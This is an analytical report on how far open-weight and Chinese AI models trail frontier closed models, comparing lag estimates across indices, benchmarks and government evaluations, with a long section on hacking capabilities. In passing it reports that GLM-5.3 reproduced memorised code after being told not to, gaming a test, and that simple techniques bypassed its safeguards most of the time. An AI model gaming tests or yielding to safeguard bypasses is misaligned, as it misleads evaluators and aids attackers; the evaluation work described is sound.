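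- **Backward-looking:** on 20 January 2025, how long ago did the leader reach the level that the follower has reached today?
- **Forward-looking:** on 12 September 2024, how long will it take a follower to reach the level that the leader has reached today?

The backward-looking and forward-looking figures are both 4.3 months, but nobody could know the forward-looking one until January. Most published figures are backward-looking because a forward-looking figure for today's best model is a forecast.

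Rule-makers mostly need a forecast of how long it will take other developers' models to match a dangerous capability found in a new model. The backward-looking lag is a biased guide because it covers only levels that followers have already reached. The figures leave out any skill that is unusually hard to copy until somebody copies it.

The forward-looking lag also depends on what the leaders do next. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people who want American companies to slow down should ask how large the gap would be after a slowdown. That gap could be much larger or smaller than today's.

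Followers' lag in time and their gap in score can change independently. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index, a scale from Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Anthropic had by then released Fable 5.2, which scores 368 to Kimi's 337. That release immediately widened the gap but did not change the lag.

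A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Suppose a single follower released a model every six months, each three months behind the frontier on release day. The follower's lag would grow from three months to nine before each new release, and average six.

### Open-weight models as a stand-in for followers

Most of these studies compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, partly because open-weight models are easier to study. Anyone can test an open-weight model for as long as they like, its developer can't quietly change it, and the date its weights became public is easy to establish. The comparison also suits the policy question, because once open weights provide a capability, anyone with enough hardware can use it.

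The open-weight lag leaves out followers' closed models, such as Meta's Muse Spark and some of Alibaba's Qwen models. Muse Spark came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on the May version of the ECI, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. The highest-scoring open-weight model that month, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. So at least one developer was closer to the leaders than the open-weight lag would suggest.

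The open-weight lag from July 2024 onwards is almost the same when only Chinese models are counted. The best American open-weight model is further behind. Raschka estimates that Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on 1 December 2026.

### Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison

Epoch AI measured the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and took the average. For each day, the analysts:

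1. found the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far;
2. compared it with every model that had ever held the top score;
3. found the most recent date on which the top model was not significantly better than the open one;
4. counted the days since that date.

The average lag was four months. The average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

The four-month figure depends on what "significantly better" means. An open model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the bootstrap refits, even if it was behind in as many as 95%. When the analysts instead required the open model's score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

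The capability gap offers a way to check these figures. The top ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year:

8 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.57 years, or about 7 months

The interval of 7 to 11 points converts to 6 to 9.4 months. This range fits the stricter test much better than the headline figure does, so four months is best read as the shortest average lag consistent with the noise in the scores.

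Some of the remaining difference arises because the frontier moves in jumps. In the May scores, Kimi K2.6 was between GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), and it came out 8.4 months after the first and 5.0 months after the second. Most analysts count from the stronger model, which gives the shorter lag. A straight line between the two scores would put Kimi K2.6 about 6.8 months behind. Because of these jumps, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, recommends fitting a smooth line through the whole frontier, although this can hide a sudden change in pace.

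### Timing each benchmark separately

Analysts can also measure the lag on individual benchmarks, without a combined index. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measure the time between a closed model first passing each threshold and an open model doing so.

Data up to spring 2026 from 17 benchmarks give about 110 usable intervals. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. The private benchmarks include FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and METR's time horizons.

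The threshold method can give longer lags than a combined index even when the underlying scores are the same. Suppose three closed models pass 20% in January, 30% in April and 40% in July, and an open model then jumps from 15% to 42% in October. The open model closes three gaps at once, which had been open for nine, six and three months, an average of six. An analyst who only looked up when a closed model first matched the new score would report a lag close to three months. The threshold method instead measures how long the gaps that followers close have typically been open.

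That can't explain the difference between public and private tests, because the method was the same for both. But the method has other weaknesses. Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so somebody has to judge whether an untested model would have passed a threshold first. Here an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the initial judgements, and people overruled some of them. Some of the public scores come from the developers themselves. The first model to pass a threshold has also often had a lucky run. Benchmarks typically include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of a lucky score, which makes the lag look too long.

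### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found a lag similar to the private-test result using a different method. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, the model was level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old.

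CAISI uses the same basic formula as the ECI, but without the slopes. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points means three times the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5, the leader at the time, scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800:

3^((1260 − 800) / 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 12.5 times as high. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which allows for anything between about 10 and 16 times. Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it three times DeepSeek's odds. What this means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

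| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 75% | 93% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

A user would hardly notice the difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on easy tasks, but on hard tasks GPT-5.5 succeeds more than half the time, while DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always fails.

The gap varied across the nine benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on both science tests and all three mathematics contests. It was far behind on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles (46% vs. 79%), on PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another language (44% vs. 78%), and on the hacking benchmark.

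That pattern supports the best objection to the eight-month figure. CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each and software engineering had two, so the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst made up half the total. If CAISI had weighted all nine benchmarks equally, those three would have made up a third, and the lag would probably have been shorter. The PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public, so outsiders can't check those results. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only part of the test.

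Some people will also distrust CAISI as a source because it is a US government body that grades Chinese models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* says many of the people who shape the American discussion have an incentive to make the best open models look weaker than they are. That claim isn't about CAISI, but people could suspect CAISI of the same incentive.

CAISI has a good reply to the charge of cherry-picking, because it committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran DeepSeek's model on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check the set-up. It also gave models the same budgets and tools. DeepSeek had chosen its own benchmarks too, and had a stronger incentive to flatter the model.

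There is no correct weight for abstract puzzles or hacking in a measure of general capability, and a regulator worried about hacking might want to give it even more weight than CAISI does. The eight-month figure is credible for CAISI's mix of skills, but the same results would support a much shorter lag on mathematics and science alone.

### One model, several lags

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another index from Artificial Analysis, the Intelligence Index, and found DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind. Three months later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 produced a similar spread:

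| Model | Scale | Lag at release | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | about 2 months | CAISI, from DeepSeek's data |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's nine benchmarks | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Progress Index | 3.1 months | Raschka |
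| Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |

The choice of benchmarks probably explains most of this. Tests of agents and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, by scaling01's count. These measure the skills that customers pay for and followers have worked on hardest, so scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. The ECI uses many more tests and estimates each one's difficulty from the data. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on the ECI.

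Followers also train towards public tests, which inflates their scores on every index built from such tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy way to do this, in which a developer builds many practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark and uses them for reinforcement learning. Leaders can do the same, but closed developers have more paying customers and get more feedback from real use, so they may depend less on benchmark scores to guide their work. If that's right, the lag on real work could be longer than even the private tests suggest.

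Private tests have a bias in the other direction. To keep their questions secret from the developer, testers often run an open model through other companies that promise not to keep the data. These hosts sometimes introduce bugs that make the model slightly worse. Closed models run on their developers' own systems, so they don't have this problem. CAISI avoided the problem by hosting DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and still found a lag of about eight months, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain the whole difference between public and private tests.

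Leading developers also have more access to some private tests than followers do. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and the ARC-AGI questions pass through the closed developers' services whenever someone tests their models. Any benefit from this access would lead closed models to pass thresholds too early, making the lag look longer than it is.

### Models the leaders haven't released

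All these figures use release dates, but a developer has a model for weeks or months before the public does. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They calculate that even if Anthropic's Mythos finished training as early as mid-February 2026, only 114 days passed before the release of Claude Fable 5, the related model available to the public.

An unreleased model affects the backward-looking lag only if it was the first to reach the follower's level. Kimi K3's lag on the ECI doesn't change when scaling01 includes Mythos Preview, because Kimi K3 was well below it. The effect would be large for Amazon's Ergo, which matched the score Fable 5 had reached at its release in June 2026. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April, and some version of it had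 been available to staff since 24 February. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high as Ergo, Ergo's lag would rise from 175 days to 238 days measured from the April date, or 280 days from the February date.

Followers hold back models too, so only the difference between leaders' and followers' delays matters. scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing might add another month to the lag. Cloutier and colleagues don't think safety testing explains why followers now appear to catch up faster, since long delays before release aren't new. By their figures, the delay for Mythos was at most about half as long as GPT-4's. The difference in delays makes the lag look too short at any given time, but it doesn't necessarily change the trend.

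### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, many people concluded that the lag had nearly disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* contrasted this with earlier estimates of six to twelve months. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, rejected the conventional estimate of six to eight months in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

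Artificial Analysis (2026) judged Kimi K3 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Fable 5 at 60, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. On GDPval-AA, which tests models on agentic work, it was rated 1668, up from 1190 for Kimi K2.6. Fable 5 was rated 1760, so by the standard Elo formula Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons with Kimi K3.

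Kimi K3 also ranked first in Arena's user votes on front-end code, which creates the part of a website that visitors see. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports ratings of 1,679 for Kimi K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5. The 48-point lead means people would prefer Kimi K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

The same article reports that Kimi K3 did much worse on difficult mathematics. It solved about 39% of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models on hacking.

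In Moonshot's own comparison on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and scaling01 points out that none tested advanced mathematics, long documents, or safety-relevant skills in areas such as biology and hacking. The list left out areas where Kimi K3 later turned out to be weak.

scaling01 combined Epoch AI's first results with some of Moonshot's to calculate an unofficial ECI score of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. This put Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, from February and March 2026, and gave the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. By scaling01's trend lines, it was 6.1 months. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that the score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. In the September version of the index, Moonshot's best score was 157.3, which is higher but still inside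 scaling01's interval.

Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in the areas most customers would notice and months behind in others. It was a big step for Moonshot, but on the broadest available measure, Chinese models were improving about as fast as before.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis make the clearest case that it is. They divided recent AI history into three eras, each with its own set of benchmarks, because a benchmark is no longer useful for comparing models once the best ones have nearly solved it. For each era, they measured how long an open model took to match the first leading closed model.

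| Era | First leading model | Open model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between leaders' releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months (implied) | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

The time followers take to catch up halves with each era. On a scale where the era's best model scores 100, the gap at the start of an era also fell, from 35.8 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B to 12.1 between o1 and the first DeepSeek-R1.

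Three eras are very few data points, and the result depends on which models one picks. Opus 4.5 marks the start of the agentic era because experts found it reliable, but GPT-5.2, released the following month, did better on the same benchmarks. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and using that pair for the third figure makes the improvement well short of a halving. The reasoning era is just as sensitive to the choice of models. On the Progress Index, the original DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, about half the lag SemiAnalysis found for that era.

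The leaders have also started releasing models more often. In every era, at the average intervals in the table, they released between two and three models in the time it took an open model to match the first one. Newer releases may be smaller steps, so this doesn't prove that followers have made no progress. But a follower that takes 4.8 months to match one model can still be several models behind by then.

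Other results disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Among the 23 open models, out of 324, that yaroslavvb identified as the best open model at release, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and fell to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. On the 17 benchmarks with separate clocks, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since, on both public and private tests. These starting points are less than a month apart, but R1 was a reasoning model and DeepSeek-V3 was not, so the lag falls when measured from V3 but can rise when measured from R1.

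In October 2025, Epoch AI first estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points since January 2023. Its later estimate of four months and 8 points is slightly larger, but the interval around the 8-point gap starts at 7 points, so the increase may not be real. These figures are not evidence that the lag has halved.

The most recent results, all on the Progress Index, show Moonshot getting closer. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Lags this short are not new, since Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024. The private-test figures predate both Kimi models, and the lag on those tests may not have shrunk by the same amount.

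One forecast can be compared with later results. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score in late December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's April launch, and that the overall trend for Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index in November, about seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. If Fable 5.1 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, Moonshot caught up slightly sooner than forecast, at least on an index that has tended to favour followers.

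The lag could now grow again. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.ai was behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which might not come out until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. Even if each new model were still two months behind on release day, Moonshot's average lag over the release cycle would rise from about five months to eight.

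## Measuring the lag in dangerous capabilities

When Kimi K3 came out, it was close to the frontier at building websites but well short of it at hacking. A general lag averages over such differences, so a regulator can't use it to estimate how soon another developer will have a model that can do a particular kind of harm. A rule about severe harm should be based on the time until the *first* follower reaches the harmful capability, even if that follower is mediocre at everything else.

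Researchers have measured this lag best for hacking. Testers can build a network of computers for a model to attack and use a program to check whether the attack worked, without harming anyone.

### The UK AI Security Institute's study

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026 it released its first public estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

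AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, with five attempts per task. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. GLM-5.2's average success rate was similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The GLM-5.2 result held at all four difficulty levels, although eight tasks are too few to say much about the hardest one.

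AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. The main one, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to get through, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the hacking frontier even when it was new. DeepSeek therefore lagged by more than seven months on this network, longer than AISI's overall result of four to seven months.

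The difference between GLM-5.2's two lags is smaller than it looks. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are consecutive versions released about ten weeks apart, so performing one version worse adds about ten weeks. AISI also treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than tasks and because a model that stalls on a network may either lack the skill for the next step or be unable to sustain a long plan. That ambiguity is a good reason to distrust seven months as a measure of hacking skill, but the network result may be more relevant to a rule about harm, because an attacker needs both abilities.

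In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI concludes that the lag has since narrowed. This is plausible, but the evidence for 2026 comes from two models, and DeepSeek's result on the network would fit the earlier lag of six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length network run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its real costs may have differed. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra attempts help only if failures are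 partly due to chance, because a model that can't do a necessary step will fail every time.

AISI made no effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-guarded company. This bias affects leaders and followers alike, so it may not change the lag much.

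### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared the same month and agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. It found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. Two months earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro had instead lagged further in hacking than overall, so there is no standard correction that turns a general lag into a hacking lag.

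For these tests, CAISI used versions of the leading closed models without their outer safeguards, because refusals would have lowered those models' scores and understated GLM-5.2's lag. The public can't get those versions, so for an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, the best open-weight model may already be the strongest available. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI tasked it with building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

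| Test, with scores in % | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building exploits for known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 was far behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview on both tests. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the puzzles but much worse at building exploits, so whether a model has "reached the level of Mythos" depends on which skill is tested.

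### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, within a week of its announcement. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, up from step 11 for GLM-5.2, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

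Kimi K3 got through the whole network in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models had done so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Ten runs is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly succeed once. But even a low rate may be enough for an attacker. If the true rate is 10% and the runs are independent, 20 runs give an 88% chance of at least one success, although defenders of a real network might notice the failures.

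Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 21.4% two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between reports means little. Kimi K3 trailed the leading models by much more on the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. It built none for the 41 flaws in the test, while the leading models built 20 on average. The institutes did not give the lag in months, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it rests on this one benchmark.

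### GLM-5.3 and the autumn estimates

The next follower to stand out at hacking was Z.ai. In August, it warned that its new GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

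GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 to more reinforcement learning and new synthetic training environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

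CAISI considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI estimated a longer lag of six to seven months, as Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October. That estimate compares GLM-5.3's score on the Cyber ECI, a hacking version of Epoch's index, with the earlier scores of the best closed models.

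These two estimates may describe nearly the same level of capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months ago. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, and four months before GLM-5.3's release in late August is late April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, close to both. If Epoch AI had counted from August instead, GLM-5.3 would be about level with Opus 4.6, where CAISI had already put GLM-5.2. That would be hard to reconcile with the Japanese result.

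| Open-weight model | Test | Lag in hacking | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | over 7 months (implied) | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | nearly 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking scale | 4 months | CAISI |
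| GLM-5.3 | CAISI's assessment | about 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months, probably as of October | Epoch AI |

### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only a few closed models have a new hacking capability, defenders with access to those models can use it first. They can search their own software for flaws, write fixes and install them before anyone can download a model with the same capability but no safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also urged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

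Anthropic tried to create time for preparation by giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). The partners had 140 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

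After finding a flaw, defenders have to write and test a fix, and then every user has to install it. Publishing a fix can help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in a popular browser after the developer had published the fixes but before users had received them, for about $1,000 in computing costs. Defenders therefore can't spend the whole lag looking for flaws, because fixes also have to reach users before the lag ends, and soon after they are published.

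SaferAI's Papadatos told The Next Web that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues in the same article that open models help defenders too, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. His point holds particularly for organisations that no leading developer invited into its programme, but they get the tool on the same day as attackers and so have no time to prepare.

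### Sudden jumps

AISI warns that its lag of four to seven months can't be used to predict when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Both models came out in April 2026 and brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI measured the lag by how long followers took to catch up with models released before those jumps.

Suppose the leaders gain 2 points a month on some hacking scale, and followers improve at the same rate but are 10 points behind, so the lag is five months. Then a leader releases a model that is 14 points better than its last one. Followers are now 24 points behind and, at 2 points a month, need a year to reach it. An analyst who measured the lag the next day would still get five months, because followers would still be level with where the leader was five months earlier.

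The wait can also be shorter than a year, because followers' capabilities can jump too. GLM-5.3, for example, came out ten weeks after GLM-5.2 with no new base model. If a jump comes from a training method that others can work out or are already developing, they may be able to skip some of the gradual progress that preceded it.

### Whether a follower has matched Mythos Preview

One follower has probably caught up at building exploits. AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Fasano and colleagues write that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of those techniques worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models.

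Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to stress the dangers of a Chinese open-weight model. But CAISI and Epoch AI put the model at roughly the same level. By these estimates, the lag behind Mythos Preview was 4.6 months from its public announcement to the release of the open model's weights, or six months if counted from the day in February when Anthropic's staff first had a version. Both figures are within AISI's range of four to seven months, despite the jump. This is only one case, and the next jump may be harder to copy.

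The evidence is thinner for long attacks. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios with several stages, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the tests were not identical, and GPT-6 Astra is newer than Mythos Preview. The comparison therefore shows that the leading models have improved, but it is little help in judging whether GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview was in April.

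Some of GLM-5.3's scores may also overstate its ability. Irregular found that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which let it reach correct answers without the skill the test was meant to measure. According to noze, Z.ai's published results on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, used time limits adjusted for each model's speed, so slower models got more time.

How much harm to expect is a separate question from whether a follower has reached this level. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits a claim made a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. When Lambert first wrote that, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert now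 considers "fine" too mild a word for the disruption ahead but mostly stands by the argument, because finding a flaw is only one of several steps in a harmful attack. The disclosures are also ambiguous evidence, since disclosing a vulnerability lets people start fixing it.

### Biology and other dangers

None of these studies gives a lag for biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them than the American models did and fewer than other Chinese models did. But CAISI scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right, so the result reflects safeguards rather than ability.

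General science tests don't measure the lag in biology. GPQA mixes biology with physics and chemistry, and on its hardest subset GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The closest thing to a measurement is from SaferAI, which found a lag of a few months in its one evaluation of GLM-5.2.

Biology is harder to test because a program can't check the result. Someone has to follow a model's instructions in a laboratory to find out whether they work, and this shouldn't be done with the most dangerous instructions. Testers can ask about safer substitutes or grade written answers, but the harm also depends on the reader's skill and access to materials.

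The same studies don't estimate the lag for chemical weapons or for a model's ability to escape human control, and AISI says that its results can't support conclusions about other capabilities. A regulator who needs a figure for one of these dangers now would have to use the general lag. For hacking, using the general lag would have overestimated the lag for GLM-5.2 and underestimated it for Kimi K3.

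## Estimating what it costs to reach a level others have already reached

After one follower has matched a leader's model, how many more do so depends largely on what it costs to train a model to that level and how fast that cost is falling. People often confuse this cost with the cost of training a new frontier model, which has been rising, or the cost of using a model of a given level, which has been falling. A low price for using a model doesn't mean it was cheap to train.

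### The rising cost of a frontier model

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites estimates of at least $4.6 million for the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Between these two figures, the cost almost tripled each year, which is close to the trend in hardware spending behind Epoch AI's forecast.

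Buying the hardware costs far more than one run, because the developer keeps using the chips afterwards. If chips last four years, a 100-day run on the $3 billion cluster of early 2025 uses up 7% of their life, or roughly $200 million of the purchase price.

There doesn't seem to be a public cost estimate for any single frontier training run in 2026, but total spending is better known. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

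Those totals also cover experiments and serving customers. Anthropic reportedly trained most of its frontier models with no more than 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size would take about 70 million H100-hours and cost $140 million at $2 an hour. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent in one quarter. A developer's total bill can therefore grow much faster than the cost of its largest run.

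### The falling price of use

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the most recent figure for the cost of using AI. It tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an early version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

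The price falls slowest for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. It falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running *frontier* models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. An older analysis by Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

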